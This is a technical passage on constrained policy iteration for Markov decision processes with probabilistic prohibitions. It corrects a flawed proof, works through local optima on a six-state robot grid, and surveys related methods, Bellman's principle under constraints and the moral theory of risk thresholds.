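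In some states no action passes. When the rule is simply to reach a target, $Y(s,\pi(s))$ equals $x_s$ in any state from which the agent can reach it, so the current action fails whenever compliance from there is positive but below $\lambda$. This contradicts Makarova and Abbas's remark that the current action always qualifies in such states. A permitted policy can visit states where the current action fails, provided it does so rarely.

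### Actions that lead back to the same state

Another error arises because $Y$ is calculated as if the agent takes the new action only once, but under the new policy the agent takes it every time it returns to the state.

In an extreme case, a robot earns 1 for each step it spends in the living room and nothing in the kitchen, but must reach the kitchen with probability at least 0.9. Its first policy goes there at once, so compliance is 1. The action "stay" also has $Y = 1$, because the robot still reaches the kitchen if it waits one step and then follows the old policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying once raises the value from 1 to 1.9. The algorithm therefore switches to "stay", and the robot never leaves the living room. The changed state here is the start state, so checking the threshold in the right place would not by itself prevent this.

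Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar error in a simple form of constrained policy iteration. Their example is a corridor with four positions in a row: a trap, the agent's starting position, a second position and a goal. At the starting position, the agent chooses a direction and moves that way with probability 0.7 and the opposite way otherwise. At the second position it has no choice, and it moves to the goal with probability 0.3 or back with probability 0.7. Every step lowers its utility by 1, so the agent prefers to finish quickly, even in the trap. The rule limits the probability of ending in the trap to 0.85.

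An agent that always chooses right ends in the trap with probability 0.59. The test gives 0.82 for a single move left, so the agent switches to always choosing left. It then ends in the trap with probability 0.89, which breaks the rule. The procedure that Lee and colleagues studied switches back to right, where left again appears acceptable, and so it oscillates forever. The algorithm of Makarova and Abbas switches only when this raises the value. Going back to right lowers the value, so the algorithm would stop at the forbidden policy instead of oscillating.

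Both errors can be put into one formula. Let $h$ be the probability that a run from the start state visits $s$ before it has succeeded or failed. Let $r$ be the probability that an agent that takes $a$ in $s$ comes back to $s$ before it has succeeded or failed. If $r$ is below 1, switching to $a$ changes compliance from the start state to

$$x'_{s_0} = x_{s_0} + h\,\frac{Y(s,a) - x_s}{1-r}.$$

To see why, let $g$ be the probability that the agent succeeds after taking $a$ without returning to $s$. Then $Y(s,a) = g + r x_s$, while compliance from $s$ under the new policy satisfies $x'_s = g + r x'_s$. Subtracting $x_s$ from $x'_s = g/(1-r)$ gives the fraction, and this change affects compliance from the start state only through the runs that reach $s$. For the robot in the hall, $h$ is 0.9, $r$ is 0 and $Y - x_s$ is $-0.14$, so compliance falls by 0.126, from 0.9 to 0.774. In the corridor,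 $h$ is 1 and $r$ is 0.21, so compliance falls by about a quarter more than the test predicts. If $r$ is 1, as with the robot that stays in the living room, the agent never succeeds after reaching $s$.

### Repairing the proof

To fix this, the program tests the whole changed policy from the start state before accepting an action $a$ in state $s$. It replaces the current action with $a$, recomputes compliance, and keeps $a$ only if $x'_{s_0} \ge \lambda$. The current action always passes, so the set $C(s)$ of passing actions is never empty.

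The first step of the proof then holds by construction, and the second and third are unchanged. At the end, no permitted switch has a $Q$ above the current value of its state. The policy improvement argument, with its inequalities reversed, shows that such switches cannot raise the value of any state. No permitted single switch can therefore raise the value from the start state, and Theorem 4.2 holds as stated.

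The program must change the policy one state at a time. At the two doorways, either quick move is acceptable on its own but the two together break the rule, so a program that tested each move against the old policy and then made both changes would break it. The repair also takes more computation, because the program solves a set of linear equations for every action it tests instead of one set per visit. This hardly matters on small models, and the four-state run above took 0.14 seconds in total.

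Makarova and Abbas also checked whether the final policies satisfied the formula, so their results don't depend on the faulty test alone. They report, for instance, that the final policy on the six-state grid was permitted. On a larger model, a user who trusted the theorem and skipped this check could end up with a forbidden policy.

### Comparing each action with the current policy

A less demanding solution is to compare a new action's safety with the current policy's instead of with the threshold. Lee and colleagues observe that an optimal policy only has to outperform single changes that are at least as safe as it is, whereas the faulty test admits every change that appears to stay below the threshold. In the corridor, moving left would fail the stricter comparison because its risk of 0.82 is higher than the current policy's 0.59.

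Policy improvement for constrained MDPs had a longer history by then. Chang (2006), in *A policy improvement method in constrained stochastic dynamic programming*, showed how to turn a given policy into one that performs no worse from any state. The method covers tasks with a fixed number of steps and discounted tasks without end, and repeating it leads to a local optimum. Chang (2023), in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, gives a version in which the comparison with the current policy is explicit. Let $J_\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted cost of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, with a discount factor $\beta$. The agent may use an action $a$ in state $s$ if

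$$c(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,J_\pi(s') \le J_\pi(s).$$

The new policy's cost is then no higher than the old policy's from any state, including the start state, even when the agent changes its actions in many states at once. The proof follows the step-by-step argument behind the policy improvement theorem, with costs in place of rewards.

Each round of the algorithm solves an ordinary MDP that contains only these actions, which gives the best policy within the restricted sets. The algorithm then recomputes the costs and the sets and repeats. If the values stay the same but the costs change, it must continue, because new costs can admit new actions. No round lowers the value from any state, so the algorithm settles at a local optimum. It finds the best permitted policy if the restricted sets allow that policy in some round, but this is not guaranteed.

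Chang's assumptions differ from those of Makarova and Abbas. He requires the policy to cost no more than a given reference policy from every state, which is more demanding than a budget at the start state alone. He also considers an online version that changes the action only in the agent's current state. This version stays within the limits and never lowers the value from any state. If the agent keeps visiting every state, whatever its policy, the online version also converges to a local optimum. The published paper, *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming With Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2025), presents the idea more generally. Every finite constrained MDP contains a "subordinate" problem that dynamic programming can solve, and whose solution approximates the original problem's.

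Chang's argument carries over to PCTL rules that only forbid entering certain states, with the probability of violation as the cost, and it works for them even without discounting. It fails for rules that require the agent to reach something. For example, at every step the robot in the living room can wait once more and still eventually reach the kitchen with probability 1, provided it stops waiting afterwards, but if it waits forever it never arrives.

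### How to use up the remaining allowance

The stricter comparison also reduces the reward an agent can reach, because it rules out any policy riskier than the current one, even if the added risk would stay within the limit. For example, a robot that is careful at both doorways could never start hurrying at either, even though the rule allows one quick move, because any quick move lowers its compliance.

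Chang therefore considers adding an allowance $\Theta(s)$ to the right-hand side of the inequality. He states that the new policy then costs at most $J_\pi(s) + \Theta(s)/(1-\beta)$ from each state $s$, and he proposes setting $\Theta(s)$ to $1-\beta$ times that state's unused budget. The bound is correct if $\Theta$ is the same in all states but can fail if $\Theta$ varies.

Suppose the current policy costs nothing from any state and $\beta$ is 0.9. In state $y$ the agent can take an action that costs 1 at every step. The reference policy takes this action, so the limit at $y$ is 10. The reference policy never goes from state $x$ to $y$, and the limit at $x$ is 0. The allowance is therefore 1 at $y$ and 0 at $x$. Moving from $x$ to $y$ passes the test because the move has no cost and $y$ costs nothing under the current policy. The costly action at $y$ passes because of the allowance there.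 A policy that makes both changes costs $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ from $x$, where the limit is 0. As in the doorway problem, each change is acceptable only if the agent doesn't make the other. A uniform allowance, based on the smallest unused budget in any state, avoids this error but may leave much of the budget unused elsewhere.

For long-run averages, a single allowance is the natural choice. *A policy improvement method for constrained average Markov decision processes* (2007) extends Chang's approach to agents whose average cost per step must not exceed a limit $\kappa$. The method assumes that some policy meets the limit and that any two state-action pairs have overlapping distributions over the next state. The average cost is then the same from every start state, so it doesn't matter at which state the algorithm checks the limit. If each action's cost, corrected for how costly it is to be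 in each state, exceeds the current average by at most $\Theta$, the new average exceeds the old by at most $\Theta$. An allowance of $\kappa$ minus the current average therefore keeps the new policy within the limit. The paper again proves convergence to a local optimum. The overlap assumption excludes many models, including a robot that moves one cell at a time on a large grid and any model with a trap and a separate goal, neither of which the agent can leave.

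With discounted costs or a budget at the start state, the agent can vary its allowance safely if the test accounts for allowances in later states. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines a function $L$ as the current policy's expected cost plus the allowances it would collect along the way. The allowances are small enough to keep $L(s_0)$ within the budget. The new policy must satisfy Chang's inequality with $L$ in place of $J_\pi$ on both sides. By the same step-by-step argument, its cost from the start state is at most $L(s_0)$. In the example with $x$ and $y$, an allowance that permits the costly action makes $L(y)$ 10, so the move from $x$ to $y$ no longer passes the test.

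The resulting algorithm, safe policy iteration, keeps every policy within the budget and never makes performance worse from any state. The proof that its policies converge requires extra terms that make each optimisation problem strictly convex or concave. The proof does not show that they converge to the best permitted policy.

*A policy iteration heuristic for constrained discounted controlled Markov Chains* (Chang, 2012) also extends policy improvement to randomised policies. Its method derives permitted policies from the old policy, and the new policy improves on all of them. The paper offers repeating this step only as a heuristic.

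Lee and colleagues wanted a deterministic policy that meets a probability limit in every state where this is possible. To stop the oscillation, they bar the agent from reusing any action that has broken the limit under an earlier policy. In the corridor, the policy then settles on moving right. Estimates are often wrong while an agent is still learning, so the full algorithm first considers failures within one step, whose probability doesn't depend on later actions. It then extends the horizon step by step, and an action must pass at every horizon. The sets of usable actions can only shrink, which guarantees that the policy settles but also makes it cautious. *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2024) proves that another stable method meets part of their requirements, but its policies are even more cautious. A relaxed version, in which the test depends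 on earlier decisions, gave up less reward and remained stable in the corridor, but it is a heuristic.

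## Why does the search stop at a local optimum?

On the six-state grid, the algorithm of Makarova and Abbas stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best permitted policy is worth 78.71. A calculation short enough to do by hand shows why. The two policies differed in two actions, and changing either action alone did not raise the value. The calculation also shows that the algorithm could have escaped this local optimum if it had applied the threshold only at the start state. Even with that change, a different threshold on the same grid produces a local optimum that the algorithm can't escape.

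### The grid

The grid comes from Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2013), where a robot crosses terrain with obstacles that sometimes push it off course. Makarova and Abbas added the rewards. States $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ form the top row, and $s_3$, $s_4$ and $s_5$ lie below them.

| State | Reward | Actions and their outcomes |
|---|---|---|
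| $s_0$ (start) | 1 | east: $s_1$ (0.6) or $s_0$ (0.4); south: $s_3$ (0.8), $s_1$ (0.1) or $s_4$ (0.1) |
| $s_1$ (hazard) | 2 | east: $s_2$; south: $s_2$ (0.5) or $s_4$ (0.5) |
| $s_2$ (goal) | 3 | the robot stays for good |
| $s_3$ (goal) | 20 | the robot stays for good |
| $s_4$ | 0 | east: $s_5$; west: $s_3$ (0.6) or $s_4$ (0.4) |
| $s_5$ | 0 | north: $s_2$ (0.9) or $s_5$ (0.1); west: $s_4$ |

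Published versions of the grid give different probabilities for "south" from $s_0$. The diagram in the 2013 paper has the probabilities in the table, and the paper's text is consistent with them, giving 0.8 as the highest probability of reaching a goal in one step. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Robot Navigation* (Parker, 2015) repeats the diagram. But *Robot navigation*, a tutorial for PRISM, a program that checks PCTL formulas, gives 0.5 for $s_3$, 0.1 for $s_1$ and 0.4 for $s_4$. With those probabilities, the highest value on the grid would be 159.98. Makarova and Abbas report 168.42, which is the value the 2013 probabilities give.

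With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that stays in $s_3$ forever collects $20/(1-0.9) = 200$, and one that stays in $s_2$ collects 30. The other values follow from these two. If the robot goes west at $s_4$, for instance, the value of $s_4$ satisfies

$$V(s_4) = 0.9\,\big(0.6 \times 200 + 0.4\,V(s_4)\big),$$

so $V(s_4) = 168.75$. If the robot instead goes east and then north, it ends in $s_2$, and $s_4$ is worth only 24.03.

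### The sixteen policies

The robot has two actions in each of four states and no choice in the other two, which gives sixteen deterministic policies. The table merges policies that differ only in actions with no effect on the outcome. Its last two columns give the probabilities relevant to the two rules Makarova and Abbas tried on this grid. One rule is to reach $s_2$ with probability at least 0.3. The other is to reach a goal state without passing through the hazard, with probability at least 0.85.

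| $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ | Value from $s_0$ | Reaches $s_2$ | Reaches a goal before the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| east | east | either | either | 26.03 | 1 | 0 |
| east | south | east | north | 23.77 | 1 | 0 |
| east | south | east | west | 14.64 | 0.5 | 0 |
| east | south | west | either | 78.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
| south | east | east | north | 149.77 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| south | east | east | west | 147.61 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
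| south | east | west | either | 162.80 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| south | south | east | north | 149.53 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| south | south | east | west | 146.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| south | south | west | either | 168.42 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Makarova and Abbas report values of 14.64, 26.03, 78.71, 149.53 and 168.42. They give 149.71 for the policy whose value is calculated here as 149.77, but the difference doesn't change any of the comparisons. The remaining values follow from the same equations but do not appear in their paper.

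The robot earns the most reward in $s_3$, but the first rule requires it to end up in $s_2$ in at least 30% of runs, and it can't leave either state. Going south at the start sends it to $s_3$ in 80% of runs, so no policy that does this can reach $s_2$ often enough. The best permitted policy goes east to the hazard and then south. Half of the runs then end in $s_2$, which satisfies the rule, and the other half reach $s_4$, from where the robot goes west to $s_3$.

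With no prohibition, the best policy is worth exactly 168.42, so the loss from the rule is 89.71, the figure given earlier as a minimum. Some of this loss comes from allowing only deterministic policies. Suppose the robot could choose at random between two policies before setting off, following the policy worth 149.77 with probability $\tfrac78$ and one worth 26.03 with probability $\tfrac18$. It would then reach $s_2$ with probability $\tfrac78 \times 0.2 + \tfrac18 \times 1 = 0.3$, exactly as required, and its value would be about 134.3.

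### How the run got trapped

The reported run began with a poor policy, which had a value of 14.64. The robot went east to $s_1$ and then south. When this took it to $s_4$, it moved back and forth between $s_4$ and $s_5$ forever, earning nothing.

The robot could raise its value to 26.03 by going east at $s_1$, which would avoid $s_4$, or to 78.71 by going west at $s_4$, which would make that state useful. The second change was also permitted, since the robot would still have reached $s_2$ in half of all runs. The algorithm visits the states in numerical order, so it came to $s_1$ first and made the smaller improvement. After that the robot never visited $s_4$. In the same sweep the algorithm changed the action at $s_5$ from west to north, which didn't affect the value from the start, and a second sweep changed nothing.

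The final policy goes east at $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_4$ and north at $s_5$. Three single changes show why it is a local optimum, and a pair of changes shows what it misses:

- **South at $s_1$ only.** Half of the runs now take a detour through $s_4$ and $s_5$ and still end in $s_2$, only later. The value falls from 26.03 to 23.77.
- **West at $s_4$ only.** The robot never goes there, so its value stays at 26.03. A change at $s_5$ makes no difference for the same reason.
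- **South at $s_0$ only.** The value would rise to 149.77, but the robot would reach $s_2$ with probability 0.2, which the rule forbids.
- **South at $s_1$ and west at $s_4$.** The value rises to 78.71, and the rule allows it.

The robot in the earlier example, which never enters the kitchen, gets stuck in a similar way even without a prohibition. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* makes a related point about ordinary discounted MDPs. In its counterexample, the policy takes a foolish action in a state that the agent reaches with probability zero. That action does not lower the value of the start state, so comparing policies by their value at the start state gives no reason to correct it.

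Ordinary policy improvement would still correct the action at $s_4$, because it is based on the value of that state, and going west raises that value from 24.03 to 168.75. This change makes going south at $s_1$ attractive. The reported run used the same criterion at least at $s_5$, where it accepted a change that didn't affect the value from the start state. The prohibition must therefore have stopped it from correcting the action at $s_4$.

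### Where the threshold applies

The rule applies to runs that begin in $s_0$. As long as the robot goes east at $s_1$, its probability of reaching $s_2$ from $s_0$ is 1 whatever it does at $s_4$, so the rule permits changing its action there. But a robot that starts at $s_4$ and goes west has no chance of reaching $s_2$, so a program that requires a probability of at least 0.3 from $s_4$ will reject the change to west.

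The reported run behaves like such a program, but the test that Makarova and Abbas describe would have let the change through. That test assumes that the robot goes west once and then follows its old policy. By the second sweep the old policy led from $s_4$ to $s_2$ with certainty, so the test gives

$$Y(s_4, \text{west}) = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4,$$

which is above 0.3. The action also has a $Q$ of 116.65, far above the current 24.03. An algorithm that followed the printed steps would have switched to west at $s_4$, then to south at $s_1$ in the next sweep, and finished at 78.71. Perhaps the program recomputed the probability for the whole changed policy, as the printed steps do for values, and compared the result at $s_4$ with the threshold. That would explain the run, but the paper doesn't say so.

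The policy worth 26.03 is the best one under a stricter rule. Suppose the robot must have a probability of at least 0.3 of reaching $s_2$ from the start, and also from $s_4$ if it can get there. It may then go south at $s_1$ only if it also heads for $s_2$ from $s_4$. That policy is worth 23.77, so going east at $s_1$, which is worth 26.03, is better. A designer might want a guarantee in every state, as Lee and colleagues did. In that case, the drop from 78.71 to 26.03 results from the stricter prohibition, and a better search could not recover it.

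If the rule applies only from the start, the repaired algorithm from the discussion of the proof finds the best permitted policy on this grid. It accepts a change if the whole new policy remains permitted from $s_0$ and the changed state gains value, so it accepts west at $s_4$ and then south at $s_1$. This works from any permitted starting policy because all eight policies that go east at $s_0$ are permitted and all eight that go south are forbidden. On this grid, "reach $s_2$ with probability at least 0.3" is therefore equivalent to "don't go south at $s_0$". A designer could delete south at $s_0$ and use ordinary policy iteration on the remaining actions.

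### The second rule has no trap

Makarova and Abbas again report that, for the rule about avoiding the hazard, the algorithm stopped at a local maximum without random exploration and escaped with it. They don't give the value of the policy where it stopped. Six policies satisfy this rule, as the last column of the table shows. All six go south at $s_0$, and none moves back and forth between $s_4$ and $s_5$.

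None of the six can trap the algorithm unless it is already optimal:

- From 149.77, going west at $s_4$ raises the value to 162.80.
- From 162.80, going south at $s_1$ raises it to 168.42.
- From 149.53, going west at $s_4$ raises it to 168.42 directly.

Each change is permitted and raises the value from the start state. The only single-switch local optima are therefore the two versions of the policy worth 168.42, which differ only in the unused action at $s_5$. This prohibition doesn't lower the best achievable value. If the algorithm stopped at a lower value, it can't have been at a local optimum of the problem as stated. A programming error, an early stop, or a stricter test than the printed one could explain the report. The "local maximum" may also have been the global one, since every global maximum is also local, but this would not fit the claim that exploration was needed to escape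 it.

### A trap that survives the repair

So the repaired algorithm doesn't get stuck at a local optimum under either of the published rules on this grid, but it does after a small change to the first rule. Suppose the robot must reach $s_2$ with probability at least 0.15 instead of 0.3. This permits two more policies, worth 149.77 and 149.53, which reach $s_2$ with probability 0.2. The best permitted value is now 149.77.

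Let the repaired algorithm begin with the same policy as the reported run, worth 14.64, and visit the states in the same order.

| State visited | Proposed change | Result | Value from $s_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | south | forbidden: reaches $s_2$ with probability 0.05 | 14.64 |
| $s_1$ | east | accepted | 26.03 |
| $s_4$ | west | accepted | 26.03 |
| $s_5$ | north | rejected: lowers the value of $s_5$ | 26.03 |
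| $s_0$ | south | forbidden: reaches $s_2$ with probability 0.1 | 26.03 |
| $s_1$ | south | accepted | 78.71 |
| $s_0$ | south | forbidden: reaches $s_2$ with probability 0.05 | 78.71 |

The algorithm stops 71.06 below the best permitted value because no further change helps. This time the robot has no bad actions left in unvisited states. Measured by the value of the state, every action is the best available except "east" at the start, which the rule prevents the robot from changing.

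The robot may go south at the start, $s_0$, only if it heads for $s_2$ whenever that move takes it to $s_4$, even though $s_3$ is much more rewarding. To escape the local optimum, it must therefore make three changes together, going south at $s_0$, east at $s_4$ and north at $s_5$. The resulting policy is worth 149.53. Making only one or two of these changes gives a policy that is either forbidden or worth no more than 78.71, so a search that tried every pair of changes would also fail. A fourth change, going east at $s_1$, adds the last 0.24.

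The outcome depends on the starting policy and on the order in which the algorithm visits the states. Suppose it starts with the policy that goes east at $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_4$ and north at $s_5$, which has the highest possible compliance. If it visits $s_0$ first, it switches to south there because the robot would still reach $s_2$ with probability 0.2, and it gets to 149.77 in one step. It then rejects west at $s_4$ because that would lower the probability to 0.1. If it visits $s_4$ before $s_0$, it accepts west at $s_4$, can no longer switch to south at $s_0$, and ends at 78.71 again.

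### Why Bellman's argument fails

When a prohibition covers whole runs, the actions available in a state depend on what the policy does in other states. Let $C_\pi(s)$ be the set of actions $a$ for which the policy that takes $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ everywhere else is permitted. With the threshold at 0.15, $C_\pi(s_0)$ contains both east and south if the robot would go on to $s_2$ from $s_1$ and $s_4$. If the robot would instead go west at $s_4$, $C_\pi(s_0)$ contains only east, so changing the action at $s_4$ removes an option at $s_0$.

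The proof that ordinary policy iteration finds the global optimum breaks at exactly this point. Let $\pi$ be the policy at which the algorithm stopped and $\pi'$ any other permitted policy. The proof needs

$$Q_\pi(s, \pi'(s)) \le V_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every } s,$$

meaning that following $\pi'$ for one step before returning to $\pi$ is never an improvement. When the algorithm stops, this holds for the actions in $C_\pi(s)$. But $\pi'$ can be permitted even though some of its actions are not in $C_\pi(s)$, because it makes up for them elsewhere. In the example, $\pi$ is worth 78.71 and $\pi'$ is worth 149.77. The first action of $\pi'$ is south, and $Q_\pi(s_0, \text{south})$ is 168.42. The inequality fails by a wide margin, but the algorithm may not act on it, because taking south and then following $\pi$ would break the rule.

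The proof holds if the permitted actions in each state don't depend on the other states. This was true for the threshold of 0.3, where the rule amounted to deleting one action. The search can also succeed when the sets of permitted actions depend on each other, as with the rule about the hazard, but success isn't guaranteed.

The two doorways beside the bathroom show the problem without loops or unvisited states. The rule allows a quick move at either doorway but not at both. Suppose a quick move adds 1 to the value at the first doorway and 5 at the second. If the algorithm starts with the careful policy and visits the first doorway first, it switches to the quick move there. It then can't switch at the second doorway, because that would break the rule, and it won't switch back at the first, because that would lower the value there. To reach the better policy, it would have to make both changes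 at once. Any rule that limits a total can create this problem, since an action with a small gain may use up the allowance that a more valuable action needs.

Chang describes the same difficulty for constrained MDPs. He would like a method that improves the value from one chosen start state and converges to the best value, without having to improve the policy from every state at once. He knows of no such method beyond a single update at the start state, and he expects one would be hard to develop because it would have to account for how the states depend on each other.

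### The best action can depend on where the robot started

Ordinary policy iteration relies on Bellman's principle of optimality. If a policy is optimal from the start state, it is also optimal from every state it can reach. An agent can therefore solve each part of the problem without considering how it got there. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that with a limit on expected frequencies, even a unique optimal policy can violate the principle.

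Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce his example with numbers. The process begins in state $x$. With probability 0.5 it enters a part of the model where the agent earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state $y$, the only place where the agent has a choice:

- Action $a$ leads to a part of the model that pays \$10 per step and has few enough bad states to satisfy the limit.
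- Action $b$ leads to a part that pays \$20 per step, where the agent spends 10% of its time in bad states.

The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125. If the agent starts in $x$, choosing $b$ in $y$ would give $0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15$, so it has to choose $a$. If it starts in $y$, it could choose $b$, since 0.1 is within the limit, and would earn twice as much. The right choice in $y$ thus depends on whether the agent started there or arrived from $x$.

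Haviv's example has several parts that the agent can't leave once it has entered them, as do most rules about reaching one place and avoiding another. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) treats such rules as constrained MDPs of this kind, with long-run average rewards. If the agent never leaves the target after reaching it, in the long run it spends either all or none of its time there. The expected share of time in the target therefore equals the probability of reaching it.

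Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by adjusting the limit as a run proceeds. Half of the runs from $x$ go to the part with 20% bad states, which is 0.075 over the limit of 0.125, so the other half must stay at least 0.075 under it. The limit in $y$ is therefore $0.125 - 0.075 = 0.05$. With this limit, $a$ is the only permitted action in $y$, so the original policy is optimal for the adjusted problem.

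The same adjustment on the grid shows how widely the limit can vary. With the original threshold of 0.3, suppose the robot goes east at $s_0$ and south at $s_1$. Half of the runs go to $s_2$ directly and the other half to $s_4$. If $q$ is the probability of reaching $s_2$ from $s_4$, the rule requires

$$0.5 + 0.5\,q \ge 0.3, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q \ge -0.4.$$

Since every probability satisfies this, the robot may take any action at $s_4$. With a threshold of 0.15, a robot that goes south at $s_0$ and east at $s_1$ needs $0.1 + 0.1\,q \ge 0.15$, so $q$ must be at least 0.5. In both cases, the correct threshold at $s_4$ differs from the one the designer wrote down. An algorithm can't simply compute the correct threshold in advance, because it depends on what the robot does in the other states.

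Chong and colleagues doubt that their solution would satisfy Haviv, who objected to the form of the constraint itself. Once the agent is in $y$, it will never enter the part with 20% bad states, yet that part still determines what it may do. They relate this to time consistency, a requirement from the literature on planning under risk that decisions should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. In their second example, "squander or save", the adjustment may instead make the limit unreasonably loose in states that the agent is unlikely to visit. The robot at $s_4$ is a mild case of this. It can ignore the requirement to reach $s_2$ because it already reaches $s_2$ often enough in other runs.

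Haviv proposes imposing the limit on each run instead of on the average over runs, which preserves Bellman's principle. The agent in $y$ could then choose $b$, since its present run stays within the limit. But if every run from $x$ has to comply, the original problem has no permitted policy, because half the runs break the limit whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should apply only to things the agent can control.

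Another way to restore the principle is to include the remaining allowance in the state. Kwiatkowska and Parker give an example with a time limit, asking for the highest probability that the robot on the grid reaches a goal within three steps. If the robot arrives at $s_4$ after one step, it should go east, because it then has a 0.9 chance of reaching $s_2$ in the remaining two. If it arrives after two steps, it should go west, because going east can't get it to a goal in time. The policy therefore has to depend on the number of steps taken as well as the position. For budgets on expected cost, Chang mentions similar equations by Chen and Blankenship, whose value function depends on the limits as well as the state. He adds that they are difficult to compute because the maximisation has to range over all combinations of state and limits.

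Chong and colleagues also give conditions that guarantee a policy is optimal. The policy must be permitted, and it must satisfy Bellman's equation for the reward plus the constraint multiplied by some weight. That weight must be zero if the policy leaves some of the limit unused. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the best permitted policy on the grid can't meet them. With the threshold at 0.3, it reaches $s_2$ with probability 0.5, so the weight would have to be zero, and the robot would then do better by going south at the start.

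No penalty would make this policy the best. The robot would prefer it to the policy worth 149.77 only if the penalty were at least 237 per unit of probability, but would prefer it to the policy worth 26.03, which reaches $s_2$ with certainty, only if the penalty were at most 105. So although the best permitted deterministic policy exists, neither the original Bellman equation nor a version with a penalty can identify it. Chang likewise notes that the usual Lagrange multiplier argument fails when policies have to be deterministic.

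### Risk per act and risk per plan

Moral philosophers have discussed a version of the doorway problem that arises for absolute prohibitions. Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally. If the prohibition covers every act that has any chance of doing so, it forbids far too much, and if it applies only when the agent is certain, it hardly ever applies. An obvious compromise is to apply it only when the probability of a violation is above some threshold. Jackson and Smith (2006) raise a problem for this view in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their central case, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose.

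With two such skiers, thresholds can give contradictory answers. Suppose, using the same numbers as at the two doorways, that one may shoot a skier if the probability that he is innocent is at most 0.1, and that each of the two is innocent with an independent probability of 0.06. Each shot is permissible by itself, but the probability that at least one skier is innocent is $1 - 0.94^2 \approx 0.12$, so the view appears to forbid taking both shots.

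In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that constraints protect individual persons, so the threshold applies to the risk that each person bears. They hold that no one has a claim against the combined risk that at least one of the two people is innocent. On this view, each shot is permissible, and so is firing both.

If a rule limits the risk of each separate act, the actions permitted in one state don't depend on the actions chosen in other states, so policy improvement finds the best permitted policy. PCTL rules like the ones above limit the risk of the whole plan, and the search can get stuck at a local optimum. A designer who wants an easy optimisation problem might therefore prefer limits per act, but these leave the total risk uncontrolled. If the robot hurries at twelve doorways in a row, with a risk of 0.06 at each, it is more likely than not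 to enter a bathroom at least once.

The individualist view suggests a rule between the two, which limits the total risk to each person separately. If a different person is behind each doorway, the robot could hurry at both, since it exposes each of them to a risk of at most 0.06. The limits would not interact, so the search would be easy again. But if the same person could be disturbed at either doorway, hurrying at both exposes her to a total risk of about 0.12, which a limit of 0.1 would seem to forbid. The robot's choices at the two doorways then depend on each other, as before. This is probably the usual situation for a home-care robot, which takes many small risks with the same person every day.

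## For which prohibitions can the best permitted policy be computed?

Step-by-step improvement gets stuck when the actions permitted in one state depend on the choices made in others. Some prohibitions don't create this dependence, and for some of those that do, a different method finds the best permitted policy. Whether that policy can be computed depends on the form of the prohibition and on whether the agent may randomise.

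| Prohibition | Randomised policies | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action, or event that must never happen | Exact; randomising adds nothing | Exact |
| Budget on expected total cost | Exact, by linear programming | NP-hard |
| Threshold on the probability of an event, with discounted reward | As close to the highest value as desired | NP-hard |
| Limit on total cost in every run | NP-hard; randomising adds nothing | NP-hard |

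A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also give polynomial-time methods for a large family of problems that nobody has solved that quickly, such as choosing the most valuable load that fits in a knapsack.

### Events that must never happen

If a designer forbids particular actions in particular states, a program only has to delete those actions before running ordinary policy improvement. Forbidding an event takes more work, because an action that is harmless in itself can lead to a state from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding the event.

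The program therefore computes the safe states. It starts with every state outside the forbidden set and removes each state in which every action has some chance of leaving the remaining set. Removing one state may leave another without a safe action, so the program repeats this step until there are no more states to remove, which takes at most $|S|$ rounds. In each remaining state, it keeps only the actions whose possible outcomes are all remaining states.

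A policy that starts in a safe state and uses only these actions never causes the event. Any other action, taken in a state the agent can reach, gives the agent some chance of entering a removed state. From there no policy is certain to avoid the event, because every action may lead to the forbidden set or to a state that the program removed earlier. The rule is therefore equivalent to deleting a fixed set of actions. Bellman's argument applies to the actions that remain, so policy improvement ends at the global optimum, and no randomised policy does better.

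Such a rule may leave no permitted policy. On the six-state grid, both actions in the start state can take the robot to the hazard, so no policy satisfies "never enter the hazard".

A shield, like the one in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's training runs, blocks the deleted actions as the agent runs. If the prohibition is that some event must never happen, the designer can build the shield without knowing the rewards or the exact probabilities, because the safe states depend only on which transitions are possible. If the shield is active during training, the agent learns in the restricted model, and any learning method that finds optimal policies will find the best permitted one. If the designer adds the shield only after training, the agent may get much less reward, as with the normative supervisor in its original form.

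Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, find the safe states and the best policy at the same time. Their method uses a feasibility function $F$, which is zero in a state if the current policy never breaks the rule from there. One version sets $F = \gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a violation three steps away gives 0.729. Each round has three steps:

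1. Compute the value of the current policy.
2. Compute $F$. The states where it is zero form the policy's feasible region.
3. Inside the region, switch to the highest-valued action among those that keep the agent inside. Outside it, switch to the action that leads to the lowest $F$.

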